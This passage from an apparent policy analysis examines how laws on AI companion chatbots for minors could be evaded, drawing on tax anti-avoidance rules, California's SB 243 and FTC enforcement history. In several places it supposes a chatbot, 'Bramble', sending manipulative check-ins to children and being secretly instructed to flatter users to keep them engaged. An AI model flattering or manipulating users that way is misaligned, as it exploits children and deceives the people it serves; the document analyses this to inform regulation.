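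A provider could also use its terms of service to make users waive their rights under the statute. California's privacy law makes such waivers void, and a similar clause in a chatbot law would stop Bramble from putting one above its sign-up button. The clause would not reliably keep cases in court, because federal law generally requires states to respect agreements to use private arbitration. Those agreements do not bind a state attorney general, so they mostly limit lawsuits by families.

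A clause in California's SB 243 makes the law's duties cumulative, meaning they add to duties under other laws. A covered operator therefore can't defend itself in a negligence case just by showing that it published a crisis protocol.

### The comparison with tax law

Tax authorities have dealt with formal redesigns for much longer. A company may split one transaction into five because the tax code treats each part more kindly, even though nothing else about the business changes. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority tax an arrangement as if the company had not made it. Under Canada's version, a court asks three questions:

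1. Did the arrangement produce a tax benefit?
2. Was obtaining the benefit one of its main purposes?
3. Would allowing the benefit defeat the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer used?

The rule applies only if the answer to all three is yes. A chatbot law could ask the same questions about an escaped duty.

| Change to Bramble | Escapes a duty? | Main purpose is to escape? | Defeats the law's purpose? | Duty still applies? |
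|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start chatting" button, added to avoid an account-holder rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same button, added because the sign-up form lost customers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Check-ins and affectionate persona removed to leave a companion law | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The third question protects a substantive redesign, because an operator that stops the harmful conduct has done what the legislature wanted. The second question is the weak point, because the first two operators offer children the same conversations but only one owes them protection, and a careful company will mention the sign-up form in its emails. A legislature could drop the question about purpose, but the duty would then apply to every logged-out child, which the legislature could achieve more simply by writing "user" instead of "account holder".

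The remedy is also easier in tax, because once a court disregards the arrangement, the tax authority can recalculate the bill. If a court treated Bramble's logged-out minors as account holders, the operator could turn on its filters for them, but it could not give their parents account controls because the minors have no accounts.

Tax rules include safeguards that a chatbot law might copy. The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must get an independent panel's opinion before using it. A chatbot law could similarly require the regulator to order an operator to comply before fining it for a redesign. This would partly answer the objection that companies need fair notice of what the law prohibits, but it would also let each operator try one redesign without risking a fine.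 None of the companion laws appears to contain a general anti-abuse rule.

### Delay, priorities and honest firms

General law can be very slow. Sendit allegedly began sending fake messages in early 2021. The FTC told the company in July 2023 that it was investigating, and the government sued 26 months later. A girl who received one of the first fake messages at 13 would have been about 18 when the company answered the complaint. App stores can act faster. Apple threatened to remove the app in February 2022 after many refund requests, and Rice promised that real people would send every message. But the fake messages allegedly continued until late 2024, more than a year after the FTC's notice.

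An agency also has to choose which cases to pursue. In 2026 the FTC told the Senate that enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove certain nonconsensual sexual content, was a high priority (FTC (2026)). Staff who do that work have less time to test companion apps. States have the same problem, and Colorado has budgeted no extra staff for its chatbot law.

The FTC's priorities can change after a case ends. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of helping users write fake reviews. Ferguson had opposed that order as a commissioner, but he has supported cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of accessiBe, which agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its tools made websites comply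 with an accessibility standard. A chatbot operator that advertises false safety features therefore faces a more predictable risk of FTC action than one that says nothing about safety and sends manipulative check-ins.

The FTC's most direct attempt in 2026 to apply deception law to chatbot answers concerned alleged political bias, not children (PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026)). Under a policy statement proposed in July, a developer would probably deceive users if it steered a model towards goals they did not expect and did not clearly disclose this. The theory might cover Bramble if its operator promised honest friendship while secretly instructing the model to flatter users so that they stayed longer. But the operator could cure the deception by disclosing the instructions in a prominent sentence, and the model could keep flattering users.

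Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, argues that the proposal treats editorial choices as fraud and conflicts with the First Amendment. It gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic outlook but also promises the truth, and whose provider might not know whether the disclosure was enough. Fentonmiller also notes that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers. If the FTC used unfairness law aggressively against chatbots, Congress could respond the same way.

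Honest companies face similar doubts about companionship. For example, a homework app might remember that a student panics before tests and ask how she slept. The developer can't tell from any settlement whether this is good teaching or an unfair way to keep a child using the product. A large company can pay lawyers to estimate the risk, but a small one may remove the question even if students found it helpful.
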